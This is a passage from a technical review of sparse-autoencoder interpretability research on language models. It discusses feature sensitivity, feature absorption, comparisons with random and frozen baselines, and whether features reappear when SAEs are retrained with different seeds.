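Weak activations could still be a problem if the language model uses them. Its later layers read the whole residual stream, including weak activations, and researchers hope to describe the model's computations as circuits, chains of features in which earlier ones influence later ones. For example, a later feature might respond to the sum of the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who knows only what strong bridge activations mean could explain the later feature when the bridge input is strong, but not when it is weak. A concept might even consist mainly of weak activations spread over several features whose labels don't mention it. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out. To find out whether the model uses weak activations, researchers would have to delete them and measure how its output changes.

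How much this matters depends on what the feature is for. Someone who wants to steer Claude towards the bridge can ignore the weak activations, because steering uses very high values. But weak activations matter if the feature is used as an alarm. Aizi's example is a system that shuts the model down whenever Anthropic's "code error" feature is active, which would give too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce those but let some real errors through. In the invented example, a threshold of 5 would make the label right every time but miss 90 of the 190 activations that are about the bridge.

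### When the concept is present and the feature is not active

Even those 190 activations leave out any text about the bridge on which the feature is completely inactive. Grading activations therefore can't measure the feature's sensitivity, because it can't show how often the feature misses such text.

Templeton and colleagues report a single check of the bridge feature's sensitivity. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the SAE. This is impressive as a test of translation, but it is an easy test of sensitivity because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as central an example of its subject as one can find. The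 researchers say they had trouble finding an unbiased way to produce text about a concept and left the question to future work. Aizi proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is each time. Outsiders can't do this, since Claude is proprietary.

Two months after the paper, Anthropic's researchers returned to the question in *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each of the four labels was. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on such ratings, and so did human spot checks. For snippets rated 9 or 10, the researchers counted a feature as having detected its concept if it was active on any token in the snippet, however weakly.

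Even by this lenient standard, the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature missed a passage on how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back, the transit feature missed a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. For each concept, other features in the SAE were active on more of the relevant snippets, but they often matched the label less well. The most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people, and the researchers could not interpret the most sensitive one for transit. Tourist attractions was the only concept for which they found a feature that was active on every snippet rated 9 or above, and that feature seemed to be about the history of such places.

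The bridge feature has no result. About 20 million tokens of text did not contain enough passages about the bridge to measure it.

Anthropic's researchers suspect that several features together represent a broad topic. When they looked at tokens that the brain sciences feature had missed, they found another feature that is active close to the word "brain". But they could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining such features, and they concede that the SAE may have failed to capture some of what Claude knows. They also ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. It is still the most direct evidence on Anthropic's own showcase features, and it means that the name "the brain sciences feature" is misleading, because the feature is inactive on most passages about brain science.

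### Sensitivity to a feature's own kind of text

A feature that misses text matching its label may be unreliable, or it may respond reliably to something narrower than the label. To distinguish these cases, Tian, Tian and Hu tested features without using their labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that did so most strongly, and asked a version of GPT-4.1 to write ten passages similar to them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

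Most features did well on this test. The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So a high interpretability score doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24, but bad failures were uncommon.

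Tian and colleagues also checked that the fault in those cases lay with the features, not the new passages. Human judges, including at least one of the researchers, compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

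These results look much better than Anthropic's, most likely because the two groups tested different things. A feature that responds only to popular books about neuroscience could pass the test by Tian and colleagues, because a model that sees its examples will write about such books. It would fail Anthropic's test, because "brain sciences" also covers scar tissue and nerve fibres. In support of this explanation, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatically written labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the features. They believe the labels were sometimes too general. Much of the low sensitivity may therefore come from overly general labels, but these can still mislead someone who has only the label to go by.

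Tian and colleagues also excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, or that stayed active on less than 90% of their own examples after those were cut to about 20 tokens. These two rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in the 65,000-feature SAEs. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the smaller SAEs and 0.85 to 0.87 in the larger ones. Wider SAEs also did worse in all seven types tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

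### Feature absorption

Training can also make a feature unreliable even when its label is right. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to be active on words starting with S. It detected these words with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A second feature was active on "short" instead, and on variants like "SHORT".

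The loss function used to train SAEs explains why. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for everything else about the word "short". For simplicity, suppose that both have length 1, that they are at right angles, and that the activation on "short" is **s** + **w**. The natural solution has two active features, one for each direction, and the penalty on activation is

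$$\lambda\left(1\cdot|\mathbf{s}| + 1\cdot|\mathbf{w}|\right) = 2\lambda$$

The SAE can instead learn a single feature for "short" whose direction is **s** + **w**. With a strength of 1 it reconstructs the activation just as well, and the penalty is

$$\lambda\,|\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

Training favors the second solution because it has a lower sparsity penalty. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include **s** twice. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, since the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. It can arise whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

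They confirmed this with an artificial example with a known answer. They made up four concepts, each with its own direction, and trained an SAE with four features on combinations of them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first concept's feature was inactive whenever the second was present, and the second concept's feature combined both concepts' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

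Chanin and colleagues showed that, in Gemma, the information about the letter S had moved into the "short" feature. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best separates words starting with S from other words. The "short" feature's direction matched the probe's only about a fifth as well as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When they prompted the model to name the first letter of "short", setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

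Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Together, those two features cover the whole concept. With absorption, the cases the general feature misses are scattered among features whose labels don't mention them, and the general feature's top examples seem to fit its label perfectly.

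Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, several hundred in total, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They measured it as

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another feature has absorbed the letter}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They consider this an underestimate because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. It also depends on cut-offs they chose by inspecting the data. All of their evidence from language models concerns first letters, where the right answer is never in doubt. That absorption is as common among concepts like bridges or deception is still only an inference from the mathematics, though a plausible one, since such concepts also come in hierarchies. Absorption could explain why a feature for tourist attractions is inactive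 on a passage about Angkor Wat, if the SAE has a separate feature for Angkor Wat, but Anthropic published that result before the paper on absorption and did not test for it.

### Paraphrases and the cut-off

A TopK encoder can also make a feature inactive simply because other features were slightly stronger. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, found texts on which a feature was active, and measured its sensitivity, meaning how often it stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Features active on at least half of the activation vectors nearly always stayed active. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors, which they call rare, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as they scaled the SAE from 3,072 to 12,288 features and let more features be active per token.

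To find out which change was responsible, they varied the number of active features per token and the size of the dictionary separately. Raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size made almost no difference. The extra active features also improved the reconstruction, so judging these SAEs by reconstruction error would favor the ones whose rare features were less sensitive.

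Tian and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, with sensitivity falling as the dictionary grew and rising with the number of active features. The studies differ in the type of SAE, the language model and the features they kept, so the disagreement may have no single cause. One probable cause is how they treated weak activations. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues counted any activation, and a higher limit on the number of active features admits more weak ones.

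Huang, Jiang and colleagues sorted activations by how far they were above the cut-off. When the wording changed, 94.1% of the activations closest to the cut-off disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. This is some of the best support for Anthropic's view that one can rely on strong activations but should not read much into very weak ones. However, the result comes from a small model, and a paraphrase can legitimately remove an activation if the feature responds to a particular word or grammatical form.

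Training the SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on texts that weren't used to design the method. But the averages exclude features active on less than 0.5% of the activation vectors, because there was too little data to measure them reliably. A feature for a single bridge would almost certainly be excluded.

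## Comparing the scores with random baselines

An average interpretability score of 0.9 means little without knowing what a dictionary of meaningless features would score on the same test. Anthropic found that features scored much higher than neurons. Since then, researchers have made more demanding comparisons, using SAEs trained on language models that had not been trained and SAEs that were partly random.

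### Neurons as a control

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus labeled each one, then used the labels to predict activations it had not yet seen. The features scored higher than the neurons on this test, and also when Opus graded random features and neurons on the 0-to-3 scale it had used for the bridge feature. The researchers read through samples of 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They also looked up the best-matching neuron for each of several random features and found that it had almost nothing in common with the feature.

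These checks all agree, so the third claim on the list, that randomly chosen features are more interpretable than neurons, has good support. But neurons are a weak control, partly because they tend to have several unrelated meanings and partly because features differ from them in other ways. Training forces a feature to be inactive on almost every token, its direction was fitted to the data, and it comes from the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Any of these differences could raise its score. A feature could even score well just because it responds to one easily described word, whether or not the model has learned anything about that word.

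A better control would keep the SAE, its sparsity and the text, and take away only what the language model has learned.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, built such a control. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

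| Version | What the model keeps from training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Step 0 | Nothing: these are the original weights before any training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix, with Gaussian noise in place of the weights |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, plus the learned vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output |
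| Noise control | All its weights, but every token's input vector is fresh noise each time the token occurs |

In the three random versions, "dog" always enters the model as the same vector, even if that vector is arbitrary. In the noise control, it enters as a different vector every time, so the activations carry no information about the text.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues labelled 100 random features with Llama 3.1 70B and graded the labels by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the noise control scored about that, as expected. Across model sizes and layers, the random models scored far closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Detection gave similar results.

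The result held when Heap and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary, the number of active features and the amount of training text. For the Pythia model with a billion parameters, they also trained SAEs that were far too small, with only twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and four active per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs but got similar interpretability scores, so the score can miss large differences in reconstruction quality. It does reflect some differences between SAEs, since those trained on only a million tokens scored much lower in the later layers.

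Examples from the largest model suggest that the random models' features respond to particular strings of letters. A feature from the untrained weights is active on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, training devices and running shoes. One from a re-randomised model is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In the trained model, a feature from a later layer is active on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie, Olivia Colman and Helena Bonham Carter, which have little in common as strings.

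To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token *v*, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A feature's entropy is zero if it is active only on "trainers" and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained model, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low, so their later layers added nothing more abstract. The noise control had high entropy throughout even though its features have no pattern, so entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness and has to be read together with the scores. In the random models, features active on many tokens generally had poor scores. Only the trained model had features that were active on many tokens and still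 had labels that fit.

Trained and random models therefore do differ, but the difference is obscured in the average score, partly because simple patterns tend to score higher. In the trained model's first layer, one feature is active on names such as Kreep, Kreber and Kregen. Its label, which describes words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or return, is wrong but scores 0.96. A feature from a late layer is active on the company name Procter & Gamble in all five examples shown. Its label, a vague description of word fragments, scores 0.71. If features in later layers are harder to describe, the features that distinguish a trained model from a random one can lower the trained model's average score.

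### Why structure survives a random network

It may seem odd that a network of random numbers has any features to find. Much of the structure, however, is already in the text. Words recur, each sentence contains only a few of them, and a random network is still a fixed function that treats the same word in much the same way each time. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model that multiplying by a random matrix need not destroy such structure. Suppose that each input **x** is a mixture of many concepts, of which only a few are strong at once:

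$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here **z** lists the strength of each concept, the columns of *D* are their directions, and **ε** is a little noise. A layer with weights *W* turns this into

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but **z** is the same. An SAE could still find a sparse description of the output, and each of its features would still correspond to something in the input. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In a small example with three concepts represented in two dimensions, the pattern was still visible after the data passed through a random network with such a step.

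Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues compared artificial data made from 512 concepts in 256 dimensions with unstructured noise of the same mean and variance. Before either went through a random network, SAEs could describe the structured data with much sparser activations than the noise at the same accuracy. Afterwards the gap was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. The researchers leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in the Pythia models. The noise control suggests that preserving it does, since that control used the trained weights and still scored at chance once words had lost their fixed vectors.

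In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues took the result to suggest that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised version, they write more cautiously that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that high average scores are not enough to prove it.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Random models show what a score is worth when there is nothing learned to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the language model intact and restricting what the SAE could learn. They tried three baselines:

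- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction is random and stays fixed. The encoder, which decides when the feature is active, learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The encoder again learns as usual.
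- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide when a feature is active are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these, and ordinary SAEs for comparison, on 500 million tokens of activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. Most of the results are for two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK resembles TopK but keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold.

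Besides reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on three tests. The interpretability score is the accuracy of a detection test on 200 randomly chosen features, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. *Sparse probing* tests whether a single feature can pick out a concept, such as a text's topic or its programming language. For each concept, they select the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that feature alone.

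*Causal editing* tests whether changing features can change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers train a mask to choose which feature activations on "Paris" to replace with those from "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

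The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline earned all three figures. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues don't attribute the 0.87, though the closest figure in the body of the paper is the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features per token, look less like a match when set out by baseline:

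| | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | plotted only | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Even the frozen decoder in this table partly reflects the model's real activations. Its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so they favour the directions in which the activations vary most. When the directions were instead drawn evenly from all possible ones, the decoder's probing score was 0.67.

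Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance, using three training runs per SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Each set of 30 includes the weaker baselines as well as the strongest. With only three runs, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. The headline figures also come from a layer where the gap in probing was fairly small. The gap was larger at layer 19 of Gemma, where a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.74.

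The editing results outside layer 12 are not very informative. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, the fully trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines come close to them there mainly because the trained SAEs barely work.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why random directions do so well in probing. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and in a dictionary that large, some features will correlate with the concept by chance. This can't explain the interpretability scores, because the features graded there were sampled at random from the dictionary.

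The frozen encoder is the most instructive baseline for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and only this baseline makes that mostly random. It does far worse than the others on interpretability. Still, some random directions in a trained model's activations yield features with good labels, including one for names of sports teams. A trained model presumably places related pieces of text near each other, so the text farthest along even a random direction is sometimes all of one kind. In that case the meaning comes from the language model, and the SAE has only isolated part of it.

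### How far a soft-frozen feature can move

Korznikov and colleagues rely most on the soft-frozen decoder, the only baseline that comes close to trained SAEs on both interpretability and editing. They argue that its directions stay too near their random starting points for training to have found anything meaningful. They calculate that, for a concept with an arbitrary direction, the chance that any of the 73,728 features could reach it is below $10^{-315}$.

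This rules out pointing exactly along the concept, but not leaning a long way towards it. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how far. Let **r** be a feature's random starting direction and **t** a learned direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The feature may move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

The feature's length is still 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with **r**, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with **t**. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The feature's cosine similarity with a learned direction can thus be almost thirty times what is typical by chance, and every feature in the dictionary is equally free to choose its own **t**. The encoder is also fully trained, so this baseline is far from unlearned.

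The observation that inspired the baseline supports the same conclusion. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, it reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against 0.86 at the end, while most directions had moved little. After 10%, the cosine similarities with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. They call this "lazy training" and take it as a sign that SAEs get good scores without discovering new directions. But the soft-frozen limit is therefore about the similarity an ordinary SAE has after a tenth of its training, when it has already learned a good deal.

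Korznikov and colleagues tried tighter limits, which is the right way to answer this objection. The table adds the greatest possible cosine similarity with a perpendicular learned direction, calculated as above, and the frozen decoder, whose directions are drawn uniformly at random and cannot change during training.

| Required similarity to the start | Possible similarity to a learned direction | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
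|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that the probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. For probing, completely frozen directions do slightly better than partly free ones, so the score depends little on whether an SAE has learned its directions. The editing score is still 0.68 at the tightest limit but drops to 0.56 when the directions can't move, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing. Random directions alone therefore edit poorly, but a little learning improves them considerably. The ablation doesn't include interpretability scores, so it is unclear how much of the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88 depends on its freedom to move.

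### A test with known features

All these comparisons share a difficulty, which is that nobody knows what the true features of Gemma are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they did know. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of true feature *i*, $b_i$ is 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is a random strength. In one setting, every feature was present in 0.625% of the data points. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 16, which is more like real text. Both settings have an average of 20 features present at a time. The SAEs had every advantage that their designers could give them, with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. A true feature counted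 as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

An SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong. When the features occurred equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When the frequencies were unequal, each explained 71%. BatchTopK then recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most frequent. A third design, Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, did about as badly.

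The two figures for unequal frequencies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a small share of the features produces most of the activity. By a rough calculation, the most frequent 9% account for nearly 60% of all appearances, so an SAE that finds only those features still captures most of the activity in the data. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same tendency in Claude, where rare concepts often had no feature of their own. The result with equal frequencies is harder to excuse, since no feature was rarer than any other.

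But a fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in the setting with equal frequencies and 43% in the other. This exception matters because Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the problem is training SAEs for reconstruction, which rewards any sparse description of the data, whether or not it uses the true features. TopK is also trained for reconstruction, yet it found nearly all the features when their frequencies were equal. It differs from BatchTopK only in choosing the strongest activations separately for each data point. That should be a disadvantage here, because the number of features present varies between data points, while TopK always keeps the same number of activations.

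Korznikov and colleagues reply that TopK's success is an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma's activations the frozen versions of TopK score about as well as the trained one, as with the other designs. But they also argue that the standard tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, similar scores on Gemma can't show that TopK failed to find them there. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a more structured artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs.

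The artificial data may also be harder than a language model's activations. It has one active feature for every five dimensions (20 in 100), while an SAE for Gemma with 160 active features has one for every fourteen. Unrelated directions also interfere less in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions than in 100. But the true features of the artificial data appear independently of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues believe makes the test easier. Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent. The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features, but it doesn't measure what share of the features found in Claude or GPT-4 are correct. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 also used TopK, the design that did well.

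### Matched scores as evidence

Suppose that someone wants to know whether an SAE's features reflect concepts the language model has learned, and sees that the features have a high average score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that they do should change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{learned concepts})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{no learned concepts})}$$

If random models regularly get high scores too, this factor is close to 1, and the score should hardly change anyone's mind. Heap and colleagues show that this is roughly true of average fuzzing scores. So neither a trained model's high average nor a random model's matching one is evidence about whether a laboratory has found what its model learned.

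Korznikov and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their comparisons on Gemma and Llama don't establish this, because the baseline with the closest scores has learned a great deal and the more random ones fall behind on some tests. Their results on artificial data support the conclusion better, for three of the four designs. Elsewhere they describe their work as a call for stricter evaluation, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence fits that description well. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it, repeat the training with several random seeds, and judge the gap on each test separately.

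Neither paper overturns Anthropic's finding that features are easier to label than neurons, because neither graded neurons. But since the features of an untrained network can also be easy to label, the advantage of Claude's features over neurons may come more from sparsity and regularities in the text than from anything Claude has learned. Features that are active on many different words and still correctly described by their labels are better evidence of learned concepts, since Heap and colleagues found them only in trained models. An average score over a hundred random features doesn't show how many are of this kind.

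## Checking whether the same features come back

If the fourth claim on the list is right and features are the model's own units, a second SAE trained with a different random seed should find them again, since the seed sets the SAE's starting weights and has nothing to do with the language model. Average scores can't test this, but retraining can. Failing the test counts against a feature more than passing it counts in its favour, because the SAE's design or training text could also make a feature return every time.

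### When two features count as the same

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 500 in one run has no connection with feature 500 in another. Researchers look for a feature's counterpart by comparing directions. If feature *i* of the first SAE has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the features of the second have directions $\mathbf{d}'_j$, the similarity of the closest match is

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j)$$

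Matching each feature to its closest counterpart can give several features the same match. The Hungarian algorithm is stricter. It gives every feature its own partner and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice, the two methods agree on most features.

Two features usually count as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Random directions almost never come that close. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would typically have a similarity of around 0.15. But two features with a similarity of 0.7 are still far from identical, since only 49% (0.7²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Raising the threshold lowers the share of features that come back, so that share is hard to interpret without knowing the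 threshold.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched features between the two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

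They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. About 35% of the features in a typical run were still "orphans", with no counterpart in any of the other eight. Rarely active features were the least likely to have a counterpart, though some orphans were active quite often.

Many orphans have good labels, although shared features scored higher on average. In one example, which Paulo and Belrose picked to show this kind of contrast, an orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Any single SAE therefore misses features that people would find meaningful, and a good label doesn't show that its feature would reappear after retraining.

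The overlap shrank when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active per token, and grew when they trained the SAEs for longer. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs trained with a penalty on activation, the design Anthropic used for Claude.

This helps explain an apparently contradictory result. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 and found a match above 0.7 for 94% of the features. Their SAEs used the penalty, many were smaller, and a match needed only the decoder directions to agree. The 30% and 94% figures for how many features come back are both correct, but they describe different SAEs and neither applies to the method in general.

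Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement. They report that TopK SAEs on a language model's activations can reach 0.80, but this third figure is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of pairs above a threshold. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other 30% only 0.38, the average would still be 0.80, even though nearly a third of the features had no close match.

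Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Two SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with exactly *k* active features, if different sets of *k* activations never produce the same output, and if the data contain a suitable set of examples. For a dictionary of *d* features, the theorem they use needs

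$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

such examples. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, that is about 10³⁶³. Fewer may be enough in practice, but no real SAE reconstructs perfectly either, so the theorem explains why agreement is possible without promising it for a language model.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, a feature either returns or doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each feature returns:

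$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match of at least 0.7}}{95}$$

A feature is stable here if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. Features returned in about 75% of runs on average, but few were close to that average. About half were stable and a tenth were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other designs, all with 16,384 features:

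| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on activation | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The penalty makes SAEs much more repeatable, in line with the earlier results, but they reconstruct less well at a similar number of active features. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain the gain in repeatability, because the SAEs in the second and third rows explain almost the same variance and the one with the penalty is still clearly more repeatable. However, it needs nearly three times as many active features to explain that much variance.

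The effect of dictionary size varied. When Gerasimov and colleagues doubled the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 10% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 16% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest model they tested, the unstable share never exceeded about 4%. Longer training reduced this share at first, but in the main GPT-2 setting it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

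Unstable features tend to be less interesting than stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and their labels are more often about spelling. Among labels with good scores, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. A typical label for an unstable feature is "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a typical one for a stable feature is "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations". Unstable features also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their lower frequency, and still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

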